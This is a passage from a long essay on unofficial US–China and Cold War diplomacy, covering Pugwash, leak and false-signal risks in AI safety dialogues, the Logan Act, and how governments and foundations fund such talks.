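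This balancing act makes the delegates' reports hard to interpret. In their public statement, the scientists at the 1960 Moscow conference called the discussions "cordial and constructive". In their private report, the Soviet delegates described arguing with the Americans from the start and accused Paul Doty of repeatedly provoking them. The delegates had a reason to sound tough in private, just as the scientists had a reason to make the meeting sound friendly in public. Lüscher found little evidence of what they said over dinner, when they may have been franker.

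In a 1982 letter to Pugwash, written in internal exile, Andrei Sakharov called the Soviet delegates "well-disciplined functionaries of one gigantic bureaucratic machine", according to *Two Letters to the Pugwash*, a 2026 conference paper. The letter never reached the anniversary meeting in Canada.

Sakharov was right about the discipline, but disciplined participants can still learn something and report it. The Soviet government controlled Topchiev, but it also listened to him. In June 1958 he and two leaders of the Soviet nuclear programme asked Khrushchev to let American scientists come to Moscow for unofficial talks. The leadership agreed that month, although the talks did not take place until 1960. The government also chose Mikhail Millionshchikov, who changed his mind about missile defence in 1964.

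It is much harder to show that the propaganda changed anything in the West. Some critics have called scientists who campaigned for arms control unwitting assets of Soviet foreign policy. Kraft and colleagues say the Soviet attempts to influence Western debates are well documented, but that their effect on policy is "far from clear".

### Chinese participants

Much less is known about how the Chinese government manages the people it allows to attend AI dialogues. In *International AI safety dialogues*, Guest, Aird and Heide (2023) expect Chinese participants to have closer ties to their government than Americans do, because the Chinese state has more influence over universities and companies. Their example is the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a leading developer of AI models that receives money from the national and city governments. They don't think organisers should exclude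 such people, but warn that these ties may limit what Chinese participants can say and should affect how others interpret it.

Staff at Chinese state universities generally need their employer's permission for work trips abroad, so the state can influence who attends. No one has published instructions to a Chinese AI delegation like the ones Topchiev carried, but this is weak evidence that none exist, because historians read the Soviet instructions only decades later, after the Soviet Union had collapsed.

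Chinese participants differ with one another in print, as Sun Chenghao and Xiao Qian did in their recommendations to the two governments. This suggests that they have some freedom, at least within the limits of official policy.

### Leaks

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, the American think tank that also published the 2023 report, has studied what a US–China dialogue on AI could give away. In *Topics for track IIs*, Guest and Williams (2024) describe two dangers.

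One risk is proliferation, which here means the spread of knowledge about how to build AI systems that can be used to do damage. This can happen even when participants discuss only safety, because some safety methods also make a model more useful. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, people rate a model's answers and developers train the model to give the kind of answer the raters prefer. This makes the model less likely to give harmful answers, but also easier to steer towards other goals, including military ones.

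The other danger is "unintended capabilities disclosure", in which a participant reveals how advanced a country's AI is when its government wanted to keep that secret. Some people might do this deliberately to build trust, but it is also easy to do by accident. For example, an engineer might mention that her company has started testing whether its models can help make biological weapons. Even without hearing any results, her listeners may conclude that the models have become good enough at biology to worry the company. A rival government could use such clues to decide where to invest or which weaknesses to attack.

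Guest and Williams sort the possible topics by how likely they are to cause either problem.

| Theme | Safer to discuss | Riskier to discuss |
|---|---|---|
| Company practice | How to carry out risk assessments and outside audits | Audit details that expose how a model works |
| National rules | Whether one regulator or several should oversee AI | Which dangers regulators should address first |
| International rules | Red lines and possible new institutions | Evidence from unreleased systems |
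| Spread to third countries | When researchers should hold back publication | How companies protect their models from theft |
| Causes of accidents | Published research on deceptive models | Faults seen in unreleased systems |
| Technical safety | How to keep AI systems safe when they interact | Methods that also make models more useful |

The main difference is whether participants need to use information that is not already public. The last row is partly an exception because it depends on what a method can do. Guest and Williams recommend work on interacting systems because their failures can involve machines with many different owners, as in the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading algorithms helped cause American share prices to plunge within minutes. Neither country could prevent such accidents alone, and the research is unlikely to make any single model much more powerful.

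However, a dialogue may add less to the safer topics. Two experts who discuss a published paper on deceptive models can help each other understand it, but each could have read it alone. Guest and Williams acknowledge that some of these discussions would be more productive if participants could use secret information. The memos that the Brookings and Tsinghua teams exchanged about how AI systems fail show the difficulty, because an honest list of faults can reassure a rival, but the rival can also use it to choose what to attack.

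The risk of leaks is probably small so far. Guest and colleagues argue that researchers who want to share a technical insight can already publish it or present it at a conference, while those who want to keep it secret will be especially careful in front of a rival. In addition, most participants in the current dialogues are former officials and scholars who have no valuable engineering secrets. The risk would grow if organisers answered their critics by inviting more engineers from leading companies. Organisers could reduce the risk by choosing participants who will follow the rules and keeping the discussion away from technical details.

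Guest and colleagues also worry that people who hear how dangerous AI could become will mainly notice how powerful it could become, and will want to build it faster. Their evidence is anecdotal, but they say they have seen this reaction repeatedly. They suggest spending little time on military uses, because discussing them encourages people to think about winning. That advice makes sense for a meeting of computer scientists, but the Brookings–Tsinghua group could not follow it because military uses of AI are its subject.

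### False signals

A government can read too much into a private person's opinion, as Khrushchev did in 1962 with the Pugwash statement on automatic seismic stations. That error probably did little lasting damage. His misunderstanding with Arthur Dean, an official negotiator, over the number of inspections was more serious.

A similar mistake in a crisis could be much worse. A retired American admiral, playing a war game with Chinese experts, might say that his country would not retaliate if China accidentally sank an unmanned ship. He would be giving his honest opinion, with no authority to make a promise, but a Chinese participant might report it to China's navy. Two years later, a Chinese officer might fire on such a ship, confident that Washington would not retaliate, and a new president might see the attack as a test of resolve.

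Organisers usually begin by saying that everyone speaks only for themselves. Guest and colleagues also recommend making sure participants understand how little influence some of the others have. These precautions help the people in the room, but not a minister who reads a two-line summary of what "the Americans" said.

Talks can also make a government look more cooperative than it is. In March 1958, the Soviet Union announced a halt to its nuclear tests. At the third Pugwash conference that September, Topchiev read out a friendly telegram from Khrushchev. Ten days after the conference ended, the Soviet Union abandoned the halt. Khrushchev had some excuse, because the United States and Britain had kept testing throughout the summer, but he had won the scientists' applause without giving up anything in return.

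A more serious deception followed an outbreak of anthrax that killed at least 66 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk in 1979. American intelligence suspected a leak from a germ warfare laboratory. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who doubted this, arranged unofficial meetings in the 1980s with Soviet doctors, who blamed infected meat. Some of them repeated the story to American specialists on a visit in 1988, and Meselson found it plausible. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the military was responsible. The private contacts had helped a false story gain acceptance while a huge illegal weapons programme continued. Meselson kept asking to visit the city, and in 1994 his team published evidence that the anthrax had come from a military site.

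### The Logan Act

In 1798 George Logan, a Quaker doctor from Philadelphia, went to Paris on his own initiative to try to prevent a war between France and the United States. Congress responded the next January by passing the Logan Act, which makes it a crime for American citizens to deal with a foreign government without authority if they intend to influence its conduct in a dispute with the United States or to defeat American policy. The maximum prison sentence is three years.

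Read literally, the law could cover much of Track II diplomacy. An American who privately urges a Chinese official to accept limits on AI weapons is trying to influence a foreign government on a disputed subject. But prosecutors have obtained only two indictments under the act, in 1803 and 1852, and neither led to a conviction. A prosecutor today would also have to overcome the constitutional protection of free speech. Logan himself went on another private peace mission in 1810, this time to England, and was not prosecuted.

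The Logan Act is more useful as a political threat than as a basis for prosecution. After leaving office, John Kerry met Iran's foreign minister, Mohammad Javad Zarif, several times while the Trump administration was abandoning the nuclear deal the two men had negotiated. In 2019 Trump said Kerry should be prosecuted under the act. Geoffrey Berman, then the chief federal prosecutor in Manhattan, later wrote that the Justice Department had asked his office to investigate Kerry and that the office decided not to charge him. Unlike Kerry, a young researcher may be unable to afford lawyers for such an inquiry, and might decline the next invitation to a dialogue.

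### Suspicion at home

Pugwash's American members also faced this kind of pressure. In a 1961 report for Senator Thomas Dodd, a Senate subcommittee called the conferences "communist conclaves" and portrayed the American scientists as dupes. Paul Rubinson, in another chapter of the book that contains Lüscher's study, finds that the report did little damage at first because some of President Kennedy's advisers had attended the conferences. President Johnson's administration then cut its ties with Pugwash because, according to Guest and colleagues, it feared that opponents would accuse it of dealing with communist stooges.

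The loss of access is well documented, but the accusations only partly caused it. Rubinson also blames Johnson's general hostility towards scientists and the group's constant lack of money. Pugwash still had some use even without that access, since the Americans persuaded the Soviet scientist Millionshchikov to change his mind about missile defence during Johnson's first year in office.

Many scientists had kept their distance even before Dodd's report. When Eugene Rabinowitch surveyed American scientists, 13 of the 66 members of the National Academy of Sciences who replied opposed the meetings, citing distrust of Soviet intentions and doubts that scientists were fit to discuss disarmament. Rotblat asked British scientists why they had ignored an earlier questionnaire, and 17.5 per cent said they did not want to be involved in anything political. (Another 15 per cent replied that they never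 answered questionnaires on principle.)

The European left also suspected American Pugwash of being a CIA tool. Rubinson calls this charge false too, but the group spent much more time discussing it than it spent on the accusations of communism. The private talks with Iran attracted similar charges. American participants usually risk their reputations at worst, but people from authoritarian countries, like some of the Iranians in those talks, can face prosecution.

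Guest and colleagues recommend non-partisan funding, citing Cyrus Eaton as a warning, and participants who disagree with one another about the rival country. They also suggest inviting people from other countries, so that a meeting looks less like a private negotiation between Americans and Chinese. But inviting the best experts from elsewhere would tilt the meeting toward the American side. Of the ten countries that produced the most AI research in 2022, all but India were the United States, China or clear American allies.

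Secrecy can also do harm. Organisers can protect participants by keeping their names private, but outsiders may then suspect a plot. The biologist Paul Berg, who organised a 1975 conference on the dangers of genetic engineering at Asilomar in California, thought that inviting journalists had made its recommendations more legitimate. Guest and colleagues suggest publishing the names of only the participants who would benefit from the attention.

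### Legal limits on contact

Current American restrictions affect officials and students more than private dialogues. Since 2011 Congress has barred NASA from spending money on direct cooperation with China without special clearance. It applied the same rule to the White House science office, and Congress's auditors found that the office broke the law in 2011 by taking part in official talks with the Chinese. Such rules make it harder for some serving officials to join a Track 1.5 meeting, but they don't stop a foundation from paying for a former official's flight.

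Visas can be a problem for the Chinese side. In 2020 President Trump barred graduate students and researchers with ties to institutions that support China's military modernisation. The order covers student and exchange visas rather than short business trips, but it shows that American officials distrust many of the scientists who know most about military AI. Brookings and Tsinghua avoid the problem by meeting in third countries. Some American policymakers also object to dialogue itself because they think Washington has to make concessions to China just to get talks, as Guest and Williams note.

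China restricts private organisations directly. Under a law in force since January 2017, foreign non-profits must either register with the police and find an official Chinese sponsor, or work through a Chinese partner that reports each temporary activity. An American foundation that wants to hold a meeting in Beijing therefore usually needs an approved institution as its partner. This requirement is convenient if the partner is Tsinghua, which already has the right connections, but it gives the state another way to decide who takes part.

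In December 2018 China detained Michael Kovrig, a former Canadian diplomat who worked for Crisis Group, days after Canada had arrested a Chinese executive at Washington's request. A foreign ministry spokesman said Crisis Group had not registered under China's law on foreign NGOs. China held Kovrig for more than 1,000 days and released him the day Canada released the executive. More than 140 scholars and former diplomats signed a letter warning that his arrest would make people like them more cautious about visiting China.

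Beijing has similar fears about its own experts. According to press reports, the authorities told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs in early 2025 to avoid visiting the United States, because they might reveal secrets or be arrested to put pressure on China. Such advice makes leaks less likely, but it also keeps away the engineers the dialogues most need.

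## Why do foundations pay for these dialogues, and when do governments pay?

Governments could easily afford every Track II dialogue, but people who prefer private funding argue that a government can more credibly disown talks it did not pay for. They add that a foundation can carry on after an election, is free to question official policy, and can risk a small sum on talks that will probably fail. These arguments fit some dialogues much better than others. From 2004 to 2019, the US Defense Department paid for the main unofficial talks with China on nuclear weapons, and it was more patient than some foundations.

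### What private money can do

Deniability matters most when two governments can hardly risk being seen together. *Foundations in Security*, Pasic's survey of other donors for the Rockefeller Brothers Fund in the late 1990s, reported that foundations had promoted unofficial diplomacy when direct contact between governments was difficult. A few years later the Fund itself promoted unofficial diplomacy with Iran through meetings in Stockholm. Academics from Tehran would have struggled to explain at home why they were guests of the State Department. Private money made the meetings easier to hold, but Iran's intelligence ministry later called several Track II organisations subversive.

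The best example of continuity is the Dartmouth Conference, which the Kettering Foundation supported through eight American presidencies. But a donor can offset political change only in its own country. After Mahmoud Ahmadinejad's election in 2005, Tehran suspended the Stockholm meetings even though the Rockefeller Brothers Fund was willing to keep paying for them.

Private money also gives people more freedom to disagree with their government. In 2008 William Luers and his colleagues publicly opposed Bush's demand that Iran stop all enrichment, which would have been awkward if the State Department had been supporting their work. But organisers who take a foundation's money may have to please a programme officer with opinions of his own. Geoffrey Wiseman, a former Australian diplomat, ran the Ford Foundation's peace and security programme from 1992. In the Wilson Center Digital Archive's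 *Interview with Geoffrey Wiseman* (2023), he described arranging a grant for a Washington think tank to compare two ways of stopping the spread of nuclear weapons, by treaty or by military force. He thought force was the wrong answer and hoped an open comparison would show that. He estimated that about half of his new grants went to groups he had approached himself.

Foundations' greater tolerance for failure explains better than the low cost of a dialogue why they pay when governments do not. The low cost means a foundation can afford a dialogue, but it gives a government no reason not to pay. An official who spends public money on ten dialogues may have to explain to legislators why nine achieved nothing, whereas a foundation's trustees can decide in advance that one success would be enough. Coefficient Giving, a large American funder called Open Philanthropy until 2025, says philanthropy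 can back long-term efforts "that markets and governments may overlook".

### The Pentagon's dialogue with China

In the late 1990s American officials knew little about Chinese nuclear policy and had few people to ask. Presidents Clinton and Jiang agreed in 1997 to hold a high-level nuclear dialogue, but China was reluctant to begin. The next year the United States halted exchanges between the two countries' weapons laboratories after a congressional committee alleged Chinese spying. In 2002 Bates Gill, of the think tank CSIS, held an informal roundtable in Beijing. It went well enough that the participants lobbied in Washington for a regular series.

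Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld wanted the United States and China to "demystify" their forces to each other. The Defense Threat Reduction Agency, which handles weapons of mass destruction for his department, agreed to pay for the meetings. According to *Taking Stock* (Roberts 2020), it spent about $5 million over 15 years on 22 meetings, or roughly $230,000 each, with half held in Beijing and half in Hawaii.

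CSIS ran the talks at first. Pacific Forum, a research institute in Honolulu, then took over with the Naval Postgraduate School, which belongs to the US Navy. Their two Chinese partners had ties to the armed forces and the foreign ministry. Serving officials and officers also attended, so the meetings were Track 1.5.

The first Beijing meeting, in April 2004, had 29 participants. By February 2015 about 80 people were attending, according to *US-China Strategic Nuclear Relations* (Cossa, Glosserman and Santoro, 2015). The Hawaii meetings were smaller and less evenly split between Chinese and Americans. In June 2012 eight Chinese and 25 Americans attended, according to the Naval Postgraduate School's *7th Annual U.S.-China Strategic Dialogue* (2012). Officers from China's missile force did not attend in the early years. From about 2009 they sat against the back wall and rarely spoke, and later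 they sat at the table and presented papers.

The Chinese arrived at the early meetings with prepared talking points. Santoro and Gromoll (2020), in *On the Value of Nuclear Dialogue with China*, estimate that it took three to five years to build enough trust for people to go beyond them, and four to five years to agree on what basic words meant. To the Chinese, "deterrence" suggested blackmail, so they looked alarmed when an American said his country wanted to strengthen it. The Americans used "strategic stability" to mean a situation in which neither side had a reason to use nuclear weapons or to race to build more, but the Chinese suspected it meant a plan to preserve the existing distribution of world power and hold their country down.

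In 2008 the Chinese delegates argued in front of the Americans about their country's promise never to use nuclear weapons first. The Americans learned that China had carried out a high-level review of whether to keep the promise, drop it or attach conditions. They also heard that Party leaders had decided to deal with any weakness by building better missiles before building many more. On another occasion Hu Side, China's leading nuclear weapons scientist, briefed them in detail on the modernisation of the arsenal.

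The Chinese also explained why American missile defences worried them so much. China has promised not to strike first, so it plans to fire back with whatever survives an attack. If it had 100 missiles and an American strike destroyed 90 of them, a defence that can stop ten warheads could stop everything China had left. Washington had always said that its defences were meant for countries such as North Korea and were too small to stop a large Chinese attack. That assurance did not address China's worry about a small retaliatory strike, and Roberts thinks the Chinese regarded it as evidence that Washington did not understand their strategy.

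Some of the information soon went out of date. Chinese participants insisted that China would not try to match the American arsenal. In June 2021 analysts reported that China was building more than 100 new missile silos in its western desert, which *Track-2 and Track-1.5 US-China Strategic Nuclear Dialogues* (Santoro, 2022) describes as the first public evidence of a large expansion. By 2025 China had an estimated 600 warheads and was heading for 1,000 by 2030. That is still far from parity, which is consistent with what the participants had said. But the preference for quality over numbers was no longer a good guide to what China would build, as Roberts had suspected in 2020. The experts may have described the 2008 policy accurately and had no say when their leaders changed it.

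The organisers consulted American officials before each meeting and briefed them afterwards, but Roberts found that American policy did not adapt to what the participants had learned. The Chinese asked at almost every session whether the United States accepted that each country would remain vulnerable to the other's missiles, but the American government never answered. Senior American participants said privately that this mutual vulnerability was already an "objective fact" but that no president could admit it to Congress or to allies such as Japan.

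In 2011 the Obama administration invited China to hold official talks on strategic stability. The Chinese experts apparently all advised their leaders to accept, but the Party refused. One participant complained that Beijing "was not listening to us".

This seriously disappointed the Americans, whose main hope was that the dialogue would lead to official talks. The dialogue may even have made official talks less likely. After years of American requests, the Chinese began to say that official talks were unnecessary because the two countries already had a successful unofficial dialogue. The Americans replied that they would stop paying for the unofficial dialogue if they could not have official talks.

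The Chinese hosts postponed the Beijing meeting due in autumn 2018, citing new American sanctions on the Chinese military's equipment department and its head. No missile force officers attended the 2019 meeting in Hawaii. The agency decided that year to end its support but gave the Chinese until March 2020 to schedule another meeting in Beijing. They did not schedule one, and the series ended.

The two sides explain the decline differently. Roberts says that each meeting was producing fewer new insights, fewer senior Chinese officers were taking part, and the US government felt it had to carry out its threat. The agency also wanted the money for dialogues among American allies. Yao Yunzhu, a retired Chinese major general who contributed to the volume Roberts edited, says that American visas were hard to get and that several Chinese participants were harassed at American airports. These explanations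 are compatible, since a Chinese officer who expected trouble at the airport had less reason to go to Hawaii.

The threat did not get Washington what it wanted. Official arms control talks took place in November 2023, almost four years after the series ended, and China suspended them in July 2024.

Roberts, who took part in most of the meetings, judges the series a success. Santoro and Gromoll also took part, and the agency that had paid for the dialogue sponsored their review. They think that China received more information than it gave, but that the Americans received rarer information, because most of what they told the Chinese was already in public documents. All three have reasons to be generous, but they openly acknowledge that the dialogue failed to start official talks. Roberts also complains that his own government ignored the results, which reflects poorly on the sponsor.

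### When a government will pay

The series contradicts several of the usual arguments for private money. It continued through two changes of president and lasted almost three times as long as the Stockholm meetings with Iran. It began without clearly defined objectives, mainly to "find out what we could accomplish", as Roberts put it, so at least one government agency was willing to fund something that might fail. American participants also said things that their president could not, even though everyone knew who was paying.

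Government funding did affect how the dialogue ended. When China refused to hold official talks, the Defense Department had a reason to close the unofficial dialogue that a foundation would not have had. It cared more about the official talks and could use the unofficial ones to bargain for them.

The US government seems to have paid in this case because it badly wanted information about China that it couldn't get through official channels, and because relations were good enough that sponsoring a meeting caused no scandal. Under similar conditions, the State Department sponsored another series of arms control meetings with the Chinese in Monterey from 1998 to 2016. In 2002, the US needed information about Iran just as much, but American sponsorship could have ruined the talks.

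European governments often pay for dialogues between other countries. Norway's foreign ministry supported the secret talks near Oslo that led to the Israeli–Palestinian accord of 1993, and Fafo, a Norwegian research institute, provided the cover. At first, only two academics represented the Israeli side, so Israel's government could have disowned the talks. The Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, which holds talks on AI with Tsinghua University, gets much of its money from European governments, including Norway's and Switzerland's.

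When a small, friendly country pays for a dialogue, neither side has to accept money from its adversary, and the country may gain standing as a mediator. Public and private money can also support the same dialogue. The Rockefeller Brothers Fund paid for the meetings with Iranians, but the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute hosted them. The Swedish parliament founded the institute in 1966, and the Swedish state still helps to fund it. Evangelista points out that neither the US federal government nor any American state government supported anything like the peace research institutes of Stockholm, Oslo or Frankfurt.

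The nearest American equivalent was the US Institute of Peace, which Congress created in 1984 and was funding at about $55 million a year by 2024. Besides working on conflicts abroad, it published *Enhancing US-China Strategic Stability in an Era of Strategic Competition* (2021), a collection of paired papers by American and Chinese experts on how to reduce the risk of nuclear war. Roberts and Li Bin of Tsinghua each wrote one paper in the first pair.

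In February 2025 President Trump ordered the institute to shrink to the minimum the law required. The next month his administration dismissed most of the institute's board. Staff from the Department of Government Efficiency, which was cutting federal agencies, entered the institute's headquarters with police help, and nearly all its employees lost their jobs. A federal judge ruled in May that the takeover was illegal, but an appeals court suspended her ruling in June. In December the State Department renamed the institute after Trump. Its legal charter and four decades of congressional funding had not protected it from a hostile president, which is a strong argument for having private donors as well.

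### Foundations leave too

Foundations are not always steadier funders than governments. By the early 1990s the Ford Foundation, which had paid for the first Dartmouth Conference and the scientists' study group on disarmament, was losing interest in nuclear weapons. Accounts of its reasons differ. Onderco (2025), in *Civil Society and Nuclear Risk Reduction*, writes that Ford and another donor, the W. Alton Jones Foundation, saw few opportunities for charitable money to change policy. Wiseman remembered that people in his field thought many nuclear problems were solved or nearly so, after the Soviet Union had collapsed and the superpowers had destroyed a whole class of missiles. He shifted his budget of a few million dollars a year towards work on conventional weapons and United Nations peacekeeping.

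Wiseman was recalling events from thirty years earlier, but he had made the grants himself, and his explanation fits the optimism of the time. Both accounts may be partly right, since people who think a problem is nearly solved will also see little left for a donor to do. The optimism was premature. Wiseman dates the change for the worse to 1998, when India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons.

Onderco's explanation does not fit W. Alton Jones well. Pasic's survey shows that the foundation still had its Secure World programme in the late 1990s, and Philanthropy Roundtable's *Leading the Charge* described it as one of the country's main backers of anti-nuclear work. It was spending $20 million a year on that and the environment combined. The foundation dissolved in 2001, when the founder's descendants disagreed about its direction and split it into three, according to InfluenceWatch, a conservative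 website that profiles donors.

The board of a smaller donor, the Winston Foundation for World Peace, chose to spend all its money and close because it thought the money would do more good soon after the Cold War. The foundation closed in 1999 after giving away nearly $15 million, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Winston Foundation to Close After 14 Years* (1999).

Dialogues with China on nuclear weapons grew during and after these departures, largely because the State Department and the Pentagon began to pay for them. The National Academies had also been meeting with a group of Chinese scientists since 1988. The foundations' departure does not fully explain the government funding, since the foundations and the government were both responding to the end of the Cold War and to China's rise.

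The MacArthur Foundation's departure was a bigger shock. It gave just over $100 million to the nuclear field from 2015 to 2020, according to its own *A Year of Critical Work and Tough Calls*. It estimated that this was about 45 per cent of philanthropic funding for non-governmental work on nuclear weapons. At the end of 2020 it decided to leave. Chang, Kalionzes and Schlater, three of its staff, explained in *Hard Choices and Inspiring Creativity* that the foundation "did not see a line of sight" to its goals in the time it had set.

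Those goals mainly concerned the highly enriched uranium and plutonium used in bombs, so the decision was not a judgment on dialogues. It still weakens the claim that foundations tolerate failure. MacArthur had called its programme a "Big Bet" and gave up on it after about five years, whereas the Pentagon paid for its dialogue with China for fifteen. Michael Krepon, a co-founder of the Stimson Center, wrote in *Time for a Big Philanthropic Bet* that MacArthur was leaving at a bad time, when American relations with both China and Russia were in trouble.

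MacArthur eased the loss of its funding with about $30 million in final grants, partly to "sustain critical nuclear dialogues", according to the MacArthur Foundation's *Nuclear Challenges*. Ten established organisations shared $12.8 million of it. The MacArthur Foundation's *Nuclear Challenges Capstone Evaluation and Learning Synthesis* (2024) reported that nearly half of the ten had found some replacement money, but most still worried about whether they could continue as before. Toma (2022), in *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy*, expected a funding gap of about $5 million a year even after new donors arrived, which is about what the Pentagon spent in total on its Chinese dialogue.

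Some dialogues survived. In July 2025 Harvard's Managing the Atom project, one of the ten organisations, held a Track II meeting on nuclear weapons with the American Academy of Arts and Sciences and the Shanghai Academy of Social Sciences. Peach (2026) writes in *Opportunities and Challenges for U.S.-China Nuclear Arms Control and Risk Reduction* that the American delegation briefed two State Department offices when it got home. The Chinese participants had said that people in China no longer considered the existing arsenal large enough for minimum deterrence, meaning just enough weapons to discourage an attack. An American official would have wanted to know this, since Chinese experts had spent years telling the Pentagon's guests that a small force was sufficient.

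### Who pays now

The Carnegie Corporation of New York is the most prominent of the old foundations still paying for nuclear work. In April 2025 it organised a group of donors to share the cost, and they pledged up to $10.2 million (Carnegie Corporation of New York, *New Philanthropic Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announced by Carnegie Corporation*, 2025). The other named members were Founders Pledge, PAX sapiens and Longview Philanthropy, which advises rich donors. The group received nearly 500 applications to its first open call, chose 12 and gave them a total of $5.44 million (Carnegie Corporation of New York, 2026).

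| Funder | Field | Sum | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carnegie Corporation | Nuclear | Up to $4 million, within the group's total | Two years from April 2025 |
| The whole group, including Carnegie, Founders Pledge and Longview | Nuclear | Up to $10.2 million pledged | From April 2025 |
| Longview's own programme | Nuclear | About $10 million planned | From 2022 |
| Ploughshares | Nuclear | More than $100 million | Since 1981 |
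| Coefficient Giving | AI risk | More than $300 million | Up to 2023 |

Founders Pledge estimates that philanthropic spending on nuclear security was about $47 million a year between 2014 and 2020, after which the MacArthur Foundation left the field. Funding for work on AI risk has grown quickly, and much of it comes from people who made fortunes in technology. A donor who wants to start a US–China dialogue on AI today therefore has many more potential partners than one who wants to start a dialogue on missiles. In both fields, however, the money also covers research, fellowships and advocacy, and dialogues probably receive only a small part of it.

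Both kinds of dialogue cost very little by the standards of a government budget. The Pentagon's series cost about $333,000 a year. That is less than a thousandth of the around $350 million a year received by the same agency's Cooperative Threat Reduction programme, which helps other countries secure or destroy dangerous weapons and materials. Ignoring inflation, the $5.44 million that Carnegie's group awarded in January 2026 would have paid for another 16 years of the Pentagon's series.

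### Would more money help?

The American Pugwash group struggled in the 1960s to raise the equivalent of $500,000 a year. In 2019 Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run Open Philanthropy, found it hard to imagine an influential series of conferences between top scientists still having that trouble, because philanthropists were giving away so much more than they used to. He concluded that donors should perhaps not expect to find such cheap opportunities again.

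The Pentagon's series is a good test of this. It cost less than $500,000 a year and had influential participants, but it lost its sponsor in the year that Karnofsky wrote, and no foundation restored it at its old size. When David Santoro of Pacific Forum brought a small American group to Shanghai in March 2024, Reuters described the meeting as the first informal nuclear talks between the two countries in five years. That overlooks a few other contacts, such as an arms control meeting in Shanghai described in Pugwash (2019), where several participants thought relations were at their worst in almost 50 years. Still, the two countries went a long time with few such talks because the series lacked about a third of a million dollars a year.

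But a lack of money was probably not the main reason for the gap. In 2018 and 2019 the Americans had a sponsor, but their Chinese partners could not get approval to hold the meeting in Beijing. The pandemic then closed China's borders for almost three years. In 2020 Li Bin listed the obstacles to a new dialogue as visas, sanctions on the Chinese organisations that used to take part, and the treatment of individuals at the American border. A foundation can do little about these obstacles beyond holding its meetings elsewhere.

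Trusted participants are scarce for a different reason, one that does involve money. Roberts found that the number of American experts on US–China nuclear relations had barely grown in 15 years, while China had trained many young specialists and brought in new institutions. The talks went best when the Defense Threat Reduction Agency also paid for research between meetings, so that people returned with new ideas, and the talks lost momentum after that funding stopped. Some of MacArthur's grantees similarly told its evaluators that women and people of colour who had recently entered the nuclear field were the first to leave, partly because of limited funding. Plane tickets and hotel rooms are cheap, but specialists need salaries for the ten or twenty years it takes before officials in both countries will listen to them.

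Karnofsky is therefore probably right about a series that is already influential and has both governments' permission to meet. His argument applies less well to the years before that, when the participants are unknown and the organisers cannot show any results. American Pugwash was in roughly that position when it was short of money in the 1960s.

Money is even less likely to be the main constraint in the AI dialogues. The engineers organisers most need are already well paid. A foundation could pay for a DeepSeek engineer to fly to Geneva, but it could not get permission for her to go.
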